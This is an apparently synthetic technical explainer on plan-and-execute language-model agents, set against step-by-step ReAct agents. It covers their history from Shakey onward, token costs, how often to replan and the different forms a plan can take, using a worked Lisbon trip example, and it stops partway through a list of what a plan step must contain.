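# Plan-and-execute agents: writing a plan, revising it when events diverge, and checking it against what the agent did

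## What a plan-and-execute agent is and where it came from

A plan-and-execute agent is a language-model system that writes an ordered list of subgoals before it acts, carries them out, and revises the list when events diverge from it. The name dates from 2023, but the idea of having one program write a plan and another carry it out and monitor for problems came from robotics about fifty years earlier.

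A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot book a flight or open a web page. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools, which are ordinary software functions such as a flight search or a calendar. The model makes a tool call by producing the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The software around the model, called the harness, reads the call, runs the function, and adds the result to the text the model receives on the next pass. Because the harness is conventional code, it can also log every call or refuse a payment above a set limit, whatever the model produces. Each result is an observation, and the full sequence of actions and observations is the agent's trajectory.

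### Two loops and one trip

Suppose that a researcher asks an agent to arrange a trip to a three-day conference in Lisbon for less than €1,500. The agent can read web pages, search for and book flights and hotels, and write to the researcher's calendar. The simplest design is a step-by-step agent, which chooses each action from the latest observation and has no written plan:

```
context = task
repeat:
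    thought, action = model(context)
    if action is "finish": return the answer
    observation = run(action)
    add thought, action, observation to context
```

The agent reads the dates on the conference page, searches for flights and buys a non-refundable ticket for €600. It then searches for hotels and finds that three nights near the venue cost €1,000. The loop didn't require it to check room prices before buying the flight. A capable model may well do so unprompted, but the design leaves that to the model's judgement at each step.

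A plan-and-execute agent runs a different loop:

```
plan = planner(task)
record = empty
while plan has unfinished steps:
    step = next unfinished step
    result = executor(task, step, record)   # one or more tool calls
    add step, result to record
    if result is what the plan expected: mark step finished
    else: plan = replanner(task, plan, record)
return the answer, drawn from record
```

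Here the planner might write a short plan to price flights and rooms together before booking anything. The executor runs several searches for the pricing step and reports that the rooms near the venue would break the budget. The check fails, and the replanner receives the record and revises the plan to look for a hotel farther out along the metro line. The agent has spent nothing so far. The planner could just as easily have put the flight purchase first, and following that plan would have caused the same problem. But the mistake would have been visible in the written plan before the agent spent any money, so the researcher or a second program could have caught it.

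One model can act as planner, executor and replanner, with different instructions for each role. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hybrid in which the agent makes a high-level plan and then works step by step within each item. Most of the systems below take this form, so the practical choice is usually whether to add a plan above the step-by-step loop, not whether to replace the loop.

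### Written plans and implicit ones

An agent that chooses one step at a time may also be planning. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd and Belle, 2024) calls this implicit planning, in which the model doesn't produce a plan and the designer relies on it to hold some internal plan and output the steps one by one. The paper also calls planning implicit when the model writes a plan and carries it out within a single response. It calls planning explicit when the system formalises a plan of several steps and then typically executes it over several calls to the model.

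Classifying that second case as implicit planning is useful, even though the model does write the plan down. If a plan exists apart from the work, a harness can store it, a person can approve it, and an auditor can later compare it with the trajectory. An auditor has to guess at an internal plan from the agent's behaviour. A passing remark in a step-by-step trajectory, such as a thought about doing flights first and hotels second, falls between the two. It is written, but nothing in the loop marks it as the plan or records when the agent dropped it.

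Separate plans also differ in how much they control execution. In one condition of *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the model writes a plan, and a generic step-by-step executor receives it as additional context. The plan can influence the executor but doesn't change its loop. In another condition, the harness reads which kind of plan the model has declared and passes the task to an executor built for that kind. A fixed plan runs as written, while a sequential plan changes after each step in response to the result. With a hierarchical plan, an orchestrator hands subgoals to workers. With a search plan, the system runs several candidate plans independently and a judge picks the most promising trajectory. So a plan may be advice to the executor or something closer to a program that the harness runs, and researchers were arguing over that choice long before language models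 existed.

### Shakey and its critics

From 1966 to 1972 the Stanford Research Institute built and ran Shakey, a wheeled robot that moved among a few rooms furnished with large painted blocks. A program called STRIPS wrote its plans. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains that STRIPS held a description of every action the robot could take, including what must be true before the action (its preconditions) and what the action should change in the world. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would lead from the present state to the goal. A second program, PLANEX, carried out the sequence and could skip a step that was no longer needed, repeat one that had failed, or call STRIPS for a new plan. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes a "chasm" between a planner that only prints its plan and one whose plan a robot must carry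 out in a world where things often go wrong.

Language-model agents use the same division of labour today, but they generate a plan as plausible text, without proving that it will work. STRIPS proved, within its own model of the world, that each action's preconditions would hold and that the sequence would reach the goal. That proof depended on the model being accurate. In Fikes's worked example, the robot's map has a box in the wrong place and shows a closed door as open.

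In the 1980s several researchers began to doubt that plans control action at all. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, written at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Suchman (1985) argued that plans are "resources for people's practical deliberations about action". On this view, people improvise in response to circumstances, and a plan helps them think ahead or explain their actions afterwards. Suchman compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can also see the terrain and has to work out how the two correspond.

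In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) used this point to criticize the software of the day. In what they called the plan-as-program view, a clever planner writes instructions and a dumb executor carries them out. They objected that this requires the planner to foresee and specify too much, and gives the executor no way to connect words in the plan with the particular objects in front of it. They preferred the plan-as-communication view, in which an agent uses the plan as one resource among others while continually redeciding what to do. Their program Pengi played a video game without any plan. Agre grouped it with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's work of 1986, as research that had abandoned the notion of a plan and started from continual interaction with the environment. Chapman later concluded that activity doesn't require plans and doesn't necessarily benefit from them.

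Agre and Chapman also criticized systems that replan only when they get into trouble. They likened this to "waiting for your car to hit something before bothering to change direction". Someone going to the kitchen for a pen should respond to a closed kitchen door, but also to a pen lying on a desk just outside it. A system that runs its planner only after a failure will walk past the pen. The criticism is somewhat unfair to PLANEX, which could take advantage of ending up closer to the goal than expected, but it fully applies to the second loop above, where only a bad result reaches the replanner. If the Lisbon agent came across a free room offered to speakers, that loop would not call the replanner.

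The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a reason to keep plans even if they do not control every movement. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise a person's activities over time and feed into further reasoning. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied this idea to the design of artificial agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, arguing that a major role of plans is to limit how much further reasoning an agent has to do. On this account, an intention is a commitment, so once the researcher has settled on flying in on Tuesday, choosing a hotel no longer requires weighing every train and every other day of the week. Such commitments are more useful to real agents, which have limited time to think, than they would be to an agent with unlimited time.

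Agre and Chapman's complaint was largely about executors that couldn't interpret a plan, but a language model can read "book a hotel near the venue" and work out what would count as near. Its plans are therefore closer to communication than to programs, unless the harness executes them as programs. But an executor that can interpret a plan can also depart from it, for good reasons or bad ones, which was hardly a concern with PLANEX. This is why it makes sense to compare such an agent's actions with its plan afterwards.

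### From ReAct to current agents

The standard step-by-step design is ReAct, short for "reason and act" (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At time *t*, an agent has a context *c*<sub>t</sub> = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t</sub>), which contains its observations and actions so far, and it picks the next action by a policy π(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *c*<sub>t</sub>). *ReAct* expands the set of available actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action drawn from *L* is a thought. It changes nothing outside the agent and returns no observation, but the agent adds it to the context for the next step. Some of these thoughts broke the task into parts or adjusted an earlier intention, so ReAct included implicit planning from the start.

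Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on Google's PaLM-540B. On Fever, a set of claims to verify against Wikipedia, ReAct reached 60.9 per cent accuracy, against 58.9 for acting without thoughts and 56.3 for reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, it scored 27.4 per cent, slightly below the 29.4 for reasoning alone. They examined a sample of the HotpotQA failures by hand and attributed 47 per cent of ReAct's failures to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

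The thoughts may not explain ReAct's successes. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed performance in AlfWorld, a text-based household game, to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, and found that trivial changes to the examples made performance worse. This counts against the original explanation more than against the loop, which remained in use. *As Expected?* (2026) still treats ReAct as the representative design for agents that choose one action per call to the model.

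Explicit planning came to language models through work on arithmetic problems. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that a model told to "think step by step" left out a necessary step in 12 of 100 sampled problems. They instead told the model to devise a plan and then carry it out, which raised the average accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on six sets of mathematics problems from 70.4 to 72.9 per cent. A longer prompt, which also told the model to extract the relevant variables and calculate carefully, raised the average to 76.7 per cent, so most of the improvement came with the additional instructions. These results are weak evidence about agents because the method used no tools and ran within one response, so nothing could happen between planning and execution to upset the plan.

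BabyAGI, released in the spring of 2023, worked through a task list in a loop. It sent the first task to a model, stored the result, and then had the model add new tasks and reorder the list to suit the objective. Yohei Nakajima, who wrote it, was an investor by trade, according to Fortune (2023). The original version did not carry out the model's responses, so it did little besides plan.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, combined these strands and gave the pattern its name. Its *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023) observed that prompts for step-by-step agents were growing because developers were adding more history to keep the agent on its objective and more instructions for its tools. LangChain therefore split the work between a planner, which produced a list of steps, and an executor, a ReAct-style agent that received one step at a time. In this first version the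 planner ran only once, and LangChain listed revisiting the plan as a future direction. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024) added a replanning prompt. Once the steps are done, the model uses it to either answer the user or write a follow-up plan.

The 2024 post also presented two designs by other researchers that give the harness more to do. In ReWOO, the planner can use a label to refer to a result that does not exist yet. A later step might read "search for hotels near #E1", and the harness fills in the venue when it is known. In LLMCompiler, the planner states which tasks depend on which others, and the harness starts each task as soon as its inputs are ready, so it could price flights and hotels at the same time. Both designs move back towards treating the plan as a program, and they gain speed by not calling the model to reason again between steps.

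Agents from 2026 keep the same roles and differ mainly in what information the planner receives and how often it runs. In *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026), which answers questions using search tools, the planner breaks the question into subgoals and the executor works through them in a ReAct loop. The executor then reports back, and the planner can revise the search plan if the executor got stuck. The planner for a web-browsing agent in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) receives its own earlier plans, the tool calls already made and the latest version of the page. Its instructions require it to specify for the executor what would confirm success and how to adapt if the page looks different than expected. Some coding tools show the user the plan for review before editing any files.

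*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) compares the two ends of this range. Its PlanAhead agent writes one plan from the task and a screenshot of the opening page, and the executor then has up to 30 actions to carry it out. PlanAhead serves as a comparison for an agent that writes a new plan at every step. This second design is close to a return to ReAct, because each plan applies to only one action before the next replaces it, leaving the agent very little to follow or abandon.

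## Deciding whether to plan ahead or choose one step at a time

A developer building the Lisbon agent has to decide how much of the trip the agent should plan before it acts. It could plan the whole trip, plan nothing, or write a new plan every few steps. On tasks with known tools and stable data, agents that write a whole plan have roughly matched step-by-step agents while reading far fewer tokens. There is less evidence about tasks in which the agent has to discover what it is dealing with, though choosing one step at a time should help most there.

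### What each approach offers

A written plan helps an agent stay on course over a long task. After 20 steps, a step-by-step agent has to work out what to do next from a long transcript, while an executor with a plan can read that the current step is to book the cheaper of two rooms. A plan can reduce calls to an expensive model, since a large model can write it and a cheaper one can carry it out. It also allows the parallel work and early inspection described above.

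Choosing one step at a time lets the agent use information it did not have at the start. *ActionEngine* (2026) describes a web agent that generates its whole plan in one pass and then runs it as a fixed program. Its planner has to pick search terms before seeing any results, so it can fail when a site uses different words from the task. A step-by-step agent would see the empty results page and try another word.

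Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, distinguish the two approaches by when the model runs. A step-by-step agent, such as ReAct, calls the model before every action. A planner generates the whole plan from the user's request *q* alone, *P* ~ π(*q*). If step *k* fails, it generates a new plan *P*′ ~ π(*q*, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>k</sub>, *o*<sub>k</sub>), using the same information a step-by-step agent would have at that point. A planner that can replan therefore misses only what it could have learned from steps that appeared to succeed.

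One study compared planning ahead with choosing one step at a time on about 3,000 questions that required looking up facts in a knowledge base or in Wikipedia. The planner replanned only when a tool call failed, for example by returning nothing. Across GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash, choosing one step at a time had no consistent advantage. On one set of questions, GPT-5-mini scored 90.1 per cent with whole plans and 91.2 per cent step by step. On another, Gemini-3-Flash scored 84.5 per cent with whole plans and 69.1 per cent step by step. The step-by-step version often got stuck, repeating an identical call on 29.3 per cent of those questions, against 1.9 per cent with whole plans. Qwen3 did better step by step on multi-part Wikipedia questions, scoring 61.5 per cent against 51.7 per cent with whole plans.

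These tasks were lookups in stable data, where a bad call wastes tokens but does no other harm. Otani and colleagues think choosing one step at a time may still be better for exploratory tasks, which they did not test. Their trigger for replanning would also miss the Lisbon problem, because a hotel search that returns only rooms over budget has not failed.

### The cost in tokens

Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the Lisbon trip takes 20 steps. The step-by-step agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 500 tokens that the model reads again on every later call. The plan-and-execute agent makes one planning call of 2,000 tokens and 20 executor calls of 1,500 tokens each, because the executor receives only its current step and the results it needs. If the planner also writes a new plan after every step, each replanning call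 takes 2,000 tokens plus 100 for every finished step.

```
step by step:       20 × 2,000 + 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 19)  = 135,000
plan, then execute: 2,000 + 20 × 1,500                   =  32,000
replan every step:  20 × 2,000 + 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 20)  =  61,000 extra
```

The single plan uses less than a quarter as many input tokens as the step-by-step loop, and even constant replanning uses fewer, at 93,000 in total. The gap grows with the length of the task because the loop's total rises with the square of the number of steps. The plan uses slightly more tokens than the loop for two steps (5,000 against 4,500), but far fewer for 100 steps (152,000 against almost 2.7 million).

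All of this saving comes from the short executor calls. Adding a plan to a step-by-step loop keeps the long history and uses extra tokens for the plan. *Prefix Executability* (2026) measured a hybrid in which a verifier checks the plan, the planner revises it, and a ReAct-style executor carries it out. On airline and retail tasks, the hybrid used about 14 per cent more tokens than plain ReAct with GPT-5.4, 27 per cent more with GPT-4.1 and 7 per cent more with Llama-4 Maverick. With GPT-5.4 it also took 46 per cent longer. Short executor calls, however, might leave out something the executor needs. For example, if the harness omits the time of the opening session, the executor may book a flight that lands after it.

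Prompt caching can make the step-by-step agent cheaper. When a call begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge less for that text. At the prices in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input rate, and reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal rate. This suits a step-by-step agent because its context grows only at the end. Over the 20 steps, it stores 11,500 tokens and reads 123,500 from the cache, which costs as much as 26,725 ordinary tokens, compared with 32,000 for the plan-and-execute agent without caching. On these assumptions, the step-by-step agent stays cheaper for tasks of up to about 30 steps.

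But the plan-and-execute agent can use caching too. If 1,000 of the executor's 1,500 tokens are identical on every call, its cost falls to the equivalent of 15,150 tokens, and planning is cheaper again. The saving depends on the model, because Anthropic's minimum length for cached text ranges from 512 tokens for Claude Fable 5 to 4,096 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With the higher minimum, the executor's calls would be too short to cache, and the step-by-step agent couldn't use the cache until its sixth call, which would raise its cost to the equivalent of about 40,000 tokens. The cache also expires after five minutes without use by default, so a long wait for the researcher's approval could mean paying full price again.

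Measured costs confirm that token counts alone are a poor guide to cost. In *ActionEngine*'s tests, Claude Code worked as a step-by-step web agent and read between 282,000 and 490,000 input tokens per task, but it cost about $0.40 per task, compared with $0.34 for another web agent that read far fewer. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents with and without caching. Caching cut costs by about 80 per cent with GPT-5.2 and 78 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by at most 48 per cent with GPT-4o and 41 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the saving came from a fixed 10,000-token block of instructions at the start of every call, so an agent with short instructions should save less. Otani and colleagues report that whole plans used two to three times fewer tokens, but the saving in money would be smaller wherever caching applies.

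Caching also affects where a developer should put the plan. The provider can reuse text only up to the first difference from the earlier call. If the plan is near the top of the prompt, every revision means paying full price to process everything after the change again. Putting the plan after the fixed instructions and tool descriptions keeps those in the cache.

### How often to write a new plan

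An agent can also plan at some steps and not at others. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat this as a comparison of costs and benefits. At time *t* the agent has a context *c*<sub>t</sub> and an existing plan *p*<sub>t−1</sub>, and it can either keep that plan or write a new one, *p*<sub>t</sub>. The planning advantage is the expected improvement from writing a new one:

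*A*<sub>plan</sub>(*c*<sub>t</sub>) = E[*V*(*c*<sub>t</sub>, *p*<sub>t</sub>) − *V*(*c*<sub>t</sub>, *p*<sub>t−1</sub>)]

Here *V* is the reward the agent can expect from now on if it acts under the given plan, and the average is over the new plans that the model might write. The agent should write a new plan only if this advantage exceeds the cost:

*C*<sub>plan</sub> = *C*<sub>tokens</sub> + *C*<sub>latency</sub> + *C*<sub>noise</sub>

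The first term is proportional to the length of the plan, and the second is a penalty for the time spent writing it. The third is the harm done by changing course too often. Paglieri and colleagues model it as *k*<sub>noise</sub> · *f*<sub>p</sub> · (1 − *Q*<sub>p</sub>), where *f*<sub>p</sub> is how often the agent plans, *Q*<sub>p</sub> is the average quality of its plans on a scale where 1 is perfect, and *k*<sub>noise</sub> is a constant. Frequent replanning therefore does the most damage when the plans are poor. If nothing has happened since the Lisbon agent's last plan, a new one has almost no advantage, and even a small penalty outweighs it. If the hotel prices come back too high, the old plan is worth much less and a new one is probably worth writing.

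The formula explains the trade-off but doesn't give a developer a number to use. The agent never calculates the advantage, and Paglieri and colleagues never measure *C*<sub>noise</sub> directly, because it appears in their training only as lower reward.

They first tested the idea on Llama-3.3-70B without training it further. They used two environments. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, the player gathers resources and makes tools. In a graph search task, the agent must find a target in a network while seeing only the part nearby. They told the model never to plan, to plan at every step, or to plan every *k* steps, and ran each version on 100 random seeds.

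Planning at an intermediate frequency worked best in both environments. In Crafter, the agent that planned every four steps scored 0.379, compared with 0.343 for never planning and 0.349 for planning at every step. In the graph search, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often, which fits the idea that constant replanning makes an agent reverse its decisions. But the gain in Crafter was small for the number of extra tokens it required. Planning every four steps took about 11,500 output tokens per game, roughly 20 times as many as never planning, and planning at every step took almost 39,000.

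The best planning frequency also depends on the model and the task, so planning every four steps won't necessarily suit another agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the graph search when it never planned or planned about once, perhaps because the task was too easy for it to need plans. In Crafter, it did much worse when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for its reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B got worse the more it planned, both in Crafter and in a set of text games.

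Telling the models to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, as they tended to plan always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games played by the 70B model, which had planned at intervals of between 2 and 12 steps. It then played the game itself and learned from the rewards through reinforcement learning. The resulting agent scored 0.387 with about 1,700 output tokens, slightly better than the untrained 70B model at its best planning frequency and with 85 per cent fewer tokens. An agent that went through both stages without plans scored 0.298. With reinforcement learning alone, planning lowered the score from 0.274 to 0.210.

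People could steer the trained agent by writing its plans. This let it finish Crafter by collecting a diamond, which it never did on its own, though it took about 20 attempts. Agents that had completed only the first stage of training followed human plans less reliably. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized the agent for each token of planning, it wrote fewer and shorter plans without scoring much lower. They suggest that it had absorbed some of the planning into its weights. Planning less in text is more efficient, but it makes the agent harder to inspect or steer because there is less of a plan to read or replace.

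Replanning at fixed intervals is wasteful if the agent can tell when it needs a new plan. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested agents that work alongside a partner. In one setting, an agent that replanned only when its partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations did so about twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. Agents using three other rules, including replanning at fixed intervals, replanned between 43 and 169 times and earned between 1,480 and 1,510. Replanning less often matters most when time is short. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that, for robots and other embodied agents, the replanning prompt gets longer as an episode goes on, so each new plan takes longer to produce and its timing is less predictable.

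*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) quantifies that time in simple navigation tasks, without language models. A small controller learned to choose between reacting instantly and making a plan of *k* steps. Each action took one unit of time and planning each step took α units, so making and carrying out the plan took *k* + α*k* units. Planning saved time only when reacting would have wasted more than α*k* steps. The controller received a measure of how uncertain the reactive policy was, and it reached the goal sooner than agents that always planned or always reacted. As the reactive policy improved, the controller used it more. The same may happen with language models, since a model that reliably makes good choices step by step has less to gain from a plan.

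### Whole plans and online action under formal rules

Most tests of agents record only whether the agent finished the task. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) checked every action. It described 50 tasks in English, including stacking blocks, shipping packages and finding beds for hospital patients. Each task had a hidden formal model that specified the preconditions and effects of every action, as STRIPS did for Shakey. Ten of the tasks had no solution.

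In the offline tests, the model read the description and either wrote a complete plan or declared the task impossible. In the online tests, an agent used some tools to inspect the current state and others to change it. If the agent tried an action whose preconditions did not hold, the episode ended immediately. The tests covered four models, with six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online, for a total of 1,800 episodes.

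The best offline combination, GPT-4o told to think step by step before writing the plan, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78 per cent). The best online agent, GPT-4o with ReAct, solved 16 (40 per cent). All four models did worse online. Only 7.3 per cent of the agents' actions followed a fresh check of the state. Actions with unmet preconditions ended about two thirds of the online episodes on solvable tasks.

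An online agent could in principle have done at least as well as the offline planner. It could use four calls to retrieve everything in the task description, work out the whole plan, carry it out one action at a time, and then submit, which takes 4 + |π| + 1 calls for a plan of length |π|. The limit was 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest solution, whichever was greater, so if the shortest solution had ten steps, carrying it out this way would take 15 of the 30 calls allowed. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues checked that every successful offline plan would have fit within the limit. They conclude that the online agents did worse because they committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

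This argument concerns a plan-and-execute agent, but the study did not test one online. The three designs it tested online were ReAct, ReAct with a memory for lessons, and ReAct with a critic that reviewed each action. The results therefore suggest that planning first would have helped, but they do not measure how much. The tasks also gave step-by-step agents little chance to show their strengths, because nothing changed unless the agent changed it and the agent could learn all the relevant facts at the start.

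The rule that ended an episode after one bad action put the online agents at a further disadvantage. A bad step also ruined an offline plan, but an online agent can normally read an error message and try something else. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that reporting such errors without ending the episode would favour online agents. These errors account for 84 per cent of the failed online episodes on solvable tasks, so a gentler rule could have narrowed the gap considerably. The rule is more realistic for some actions than for others. If the Lisbon agent tries to book a sold-out room, the site returns an error and nothing is lost. Buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week is much closer to the fatal errors in the study.

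The models were also old by the standards of late 2026. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without training for long reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. Models have become much better at planning since then. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave successive models 360 formal planning tasks. GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. On an easier set of planning problems, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average of about 97 per cent for Gemini-3-flash without help. So 78 per cent is no longer the upper limit for writing whole plans. However, these newer tests were all offline, so they don't show whether the gap between planning and acting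 has closed.

The models were worst at recognising tasks that had no solution. They recognised them in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9 per cent), and 13 of the 22 successes offline came from a single task in which a robot could never pick anything up. They declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 episodes. Writing the whole plan first did not help, as the rates were similar offline and online. If no combination of flight and hotel costs less than €1,500, a planner with this weakness would probably produce an itinerary anyway.

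Newer models have part of the same problem. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5 handled unsolvable tasks best, but models generally caught explicit contradictions far more often than missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when the benchmark removed a required tool. A planner might therefore notice that the researcher has asked for a three-night stay that ends before it begins, but still invent a passport number that nobody supplied.

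### A rule of choice

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends ReAct for exploratory tasks and unknown environments, and plan-and-execute for well-defined tasks with known tools. This is sensible, but it leaves out whether the agent can undo its actions and how much harm a mistake would do. No study has tested a rule that combines all these factors, so the guidance below is a judgement based on the evidence above.

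A plan is rarely worth writing for a task of two or three steps that the agent can easily undo. For a long task in a predictable setting, the agent should write the whole plan and revise it when a step fails or returns an unexpected result. If the setting is unpredictable, the plan should cover only the main stages, and the agent should choose its actions one at a time within each stage. How the plan controls execution matters more as tasks get longer, since *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* found that showing a plan to a generic loop often sufficed only for short tasks.

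An expensive or irreversible action justifies a plan even in a short task. At Anthropic's list prices for Claude Fable 5, a planning call with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about 4.5 cents. If the action is buying a €600 non-refundable ticket, the call pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a wasted purchase by even one in 10,000. Having someone check the plan costs more, but that cost can be weighed against the expected savings in the same way.

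The hardest case is a task that is both unpredictable and irreversible, because a plan written at the start would rest on guesses and a step-by-step agent might commit too early. The agent can usually split such a task into two stages. For the Lisbon trip, it could first search for flights and rooms one step at a time, since searching takes little effort and changes nothing. Once it has real prices, it could plan the bookings, check the total against the budget, and only then buy the ticket. If some bookings allow free cancellation, the plan should put those first.

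## Writing the plan

The Lisbon agent has now searched for flights and rooms, so it can plan its bookings around real prices. The flight costs €600, and three nights at a hotel farther out on the metro line cost €450. Registration costs €350 and an airport transfer €60, which brings the trip to €1,460. The researcher also wants to have dinner with a client on Tuesday, the evening of arrival, and reserving a table is free. The planner writes seven steps:

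```
1. Book the flight.
2. Book the hotel.               needs 1
3. Register for the conference.
4. Book the airport transfer.    needs 1, 2
5. Reserve the client dinner.    needs 1
6. File the cost estimate.       needs 2, 3, 4
7. Send the itinerary.           needs 4, 5, 6
```

The hotel depends on the flight because the flight determines which nights the researcher needs. The transfer depends on both, since the driver needs a landing time and an address. The cost estimate also uses the flight's price, but it doesn't have to list step 1 as a dependency, because step 2 can't finish before step 1 does.

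### Five forms of the same plan

Without its right-hand column, this plan is a numbered list, the usual form for a plan. Software can count the steps and tick them off, but only a person or another model that can interpret a step like "book the hotel" can tell whether the steps are in a workable order.

A hierarchy groups the steps under subgoals, for example travel (1, 2 and 4), events (3 and 5) and paperwork (6 and 7). Software can then check that every subgoal has steps, mark a subgoal finished when all its steps are, and confine a revision to one branch. But the grouping doesn't show dependencies between branches, such as the dinner, under events, depending on the flight, under travel.

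The right-hand column turns the list into a dependency graph. Software can check that every step listed in the column exists and that no two steps depend on each other. If the hotel cancels, the software can work out that steps 4, 6 and 7 are affected while the registration and the dinner still stand. It can't check that the dependencies are complete. If the planner left out the dinner's dependency on the flight, the graph would still be valid, and the harness might reserve a table for a time when the researcher is in the air.

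Writing the plan as program code lets it include conditions and loops, such as trying the next hotel if the first is full. Ordinary programming tools can find an undefined variable, or a date where a price should be, before the plan runs. A developer can also run the program with fake tools that return test results. But a program can pass all these checks and still book the wrong hotel. No general method can predict what a program with loops will do in every case.

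A formal planning language allows the strictest checks. The standard one is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which describes actions much as STRIPS did. As Corrêa and colleagues explain, a PDDL description has two parts. The domain file defines the types of object, the relationships between them and the available actions, and the task file gives the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The hotel booking might look like this:

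```
(:action book-hotel
  :parameters   (?h - hotel)
  :precondition (and (flight-booked) (room-available ?h))
  :effect       (and (hotel-booked ?h) (not (room-available ?h))))
```

A program can check a plan by starting from the initial state, verifying each action's preconditions, applying its effects, and testing whether the goal holds at the end. This check would catch a plan that books the hotel before the flight, even if the planner had listed no dependencies.

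The form of a plan can also affect how well a model carries it out. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* compared numbered lists, checklists of requirements, pseudocode and narrative paragraphs on 158 web tasks that an agent without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts. As executor, Qwen2.5-VL-72B solved more tasks with checklists than with numbered lists, whichever model wrote the plan. GPT-4.1-mini was most consistent with narratives. But the best result came from numbered lists, with GPT-4.1-mini as planner and Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor, which solved 10.7 per cent of the tasks at least once in five runs. The differences are small. When Qwen wrote its own plans, checklists raised its score from 2.5 to 5.1 per cent, a gain of four tasks. A developer can reasonably choose a form for the checks it allows and then test whether the executor can follow it.

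### Filling in results later

ReWOO's labels are placeholders for facts that the planner doesn't have yet, such as the landing time. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, had the planner write every step in a single call, pairing each one with a tool call and a label:

```
Plan: find out when the flight lands.     #E1 = FlightDetails[booking]
Plan: find a table two hours after that.  #E2 = Restaurants[two hours after #E1]
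```

The harness runs the tool calls in order, then calls the model a final time to write the answer from the plan and the results. Xu and colleagues name this last call the solver.

With GPT-3.5-turbo on six public question sets, ReWOO used 64 per cent fewer tokens than ReAct and averaged 60.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.3 per cent for ReAct. It also lost less accuracy when tools failed. When Xu and colleagues made every tool return "No evidence found", ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8 per cent to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4 to 13.2 per cent. Even in ordinary runs, ReAct often alternated between tools that had failed until it ran out of context. ReWOO still finished its plan when tools failed, and its solver could partly make up for the missing evidence.

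Placeholders are weak because they assume something about the result. In one kind of failure, ReWOO planned to look up a person on Wikipedia and extract their age from the page, but the page didn't give it. The problem is worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Xu and colleagues describe a household game in which the agent must put a vase in a safe, and the vase could be in any of 21 drawers, shelves and cabinets, among other places. A planner that can't look first has to plan to search all of them.

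In *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023) used placeholders to define LLMCompiler's dependency graph. A task that contains the label $1 depends on task 1, so a simple queue can schedule the tasks without calling a model. The planner releases tasks as it writes them, so the first ones can start before the plan is complete. If the right graph depends on the tasks' results, the harness sends those results back to the planner, which writes a new graph.

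LLMCompiler saved the most when tasks were independent. On film recommendations that required eight separate searches, it was 3.7 times as fast as ReAct with GPT-3.5-turbo and cost less than a sixth as much. On 113 questions whose later steps depended on earlier ones, it was about twice as fast with GPT-4-turbo and equally accurate. The trip plan would gain less. The flight and the registration can start together, and so can the hotel and the dinner once the flight is booked, but steps 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 form a chain, so even perfect scheduling would take five rounds instead of seven.

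### What a step has to contain

"Book the hotel" leaves the executor to decide how much to spend, what counts as success and when to give up. A usable step settles these questions in advance:

- The **action** is what the executor should do, in terms of the tools it has.
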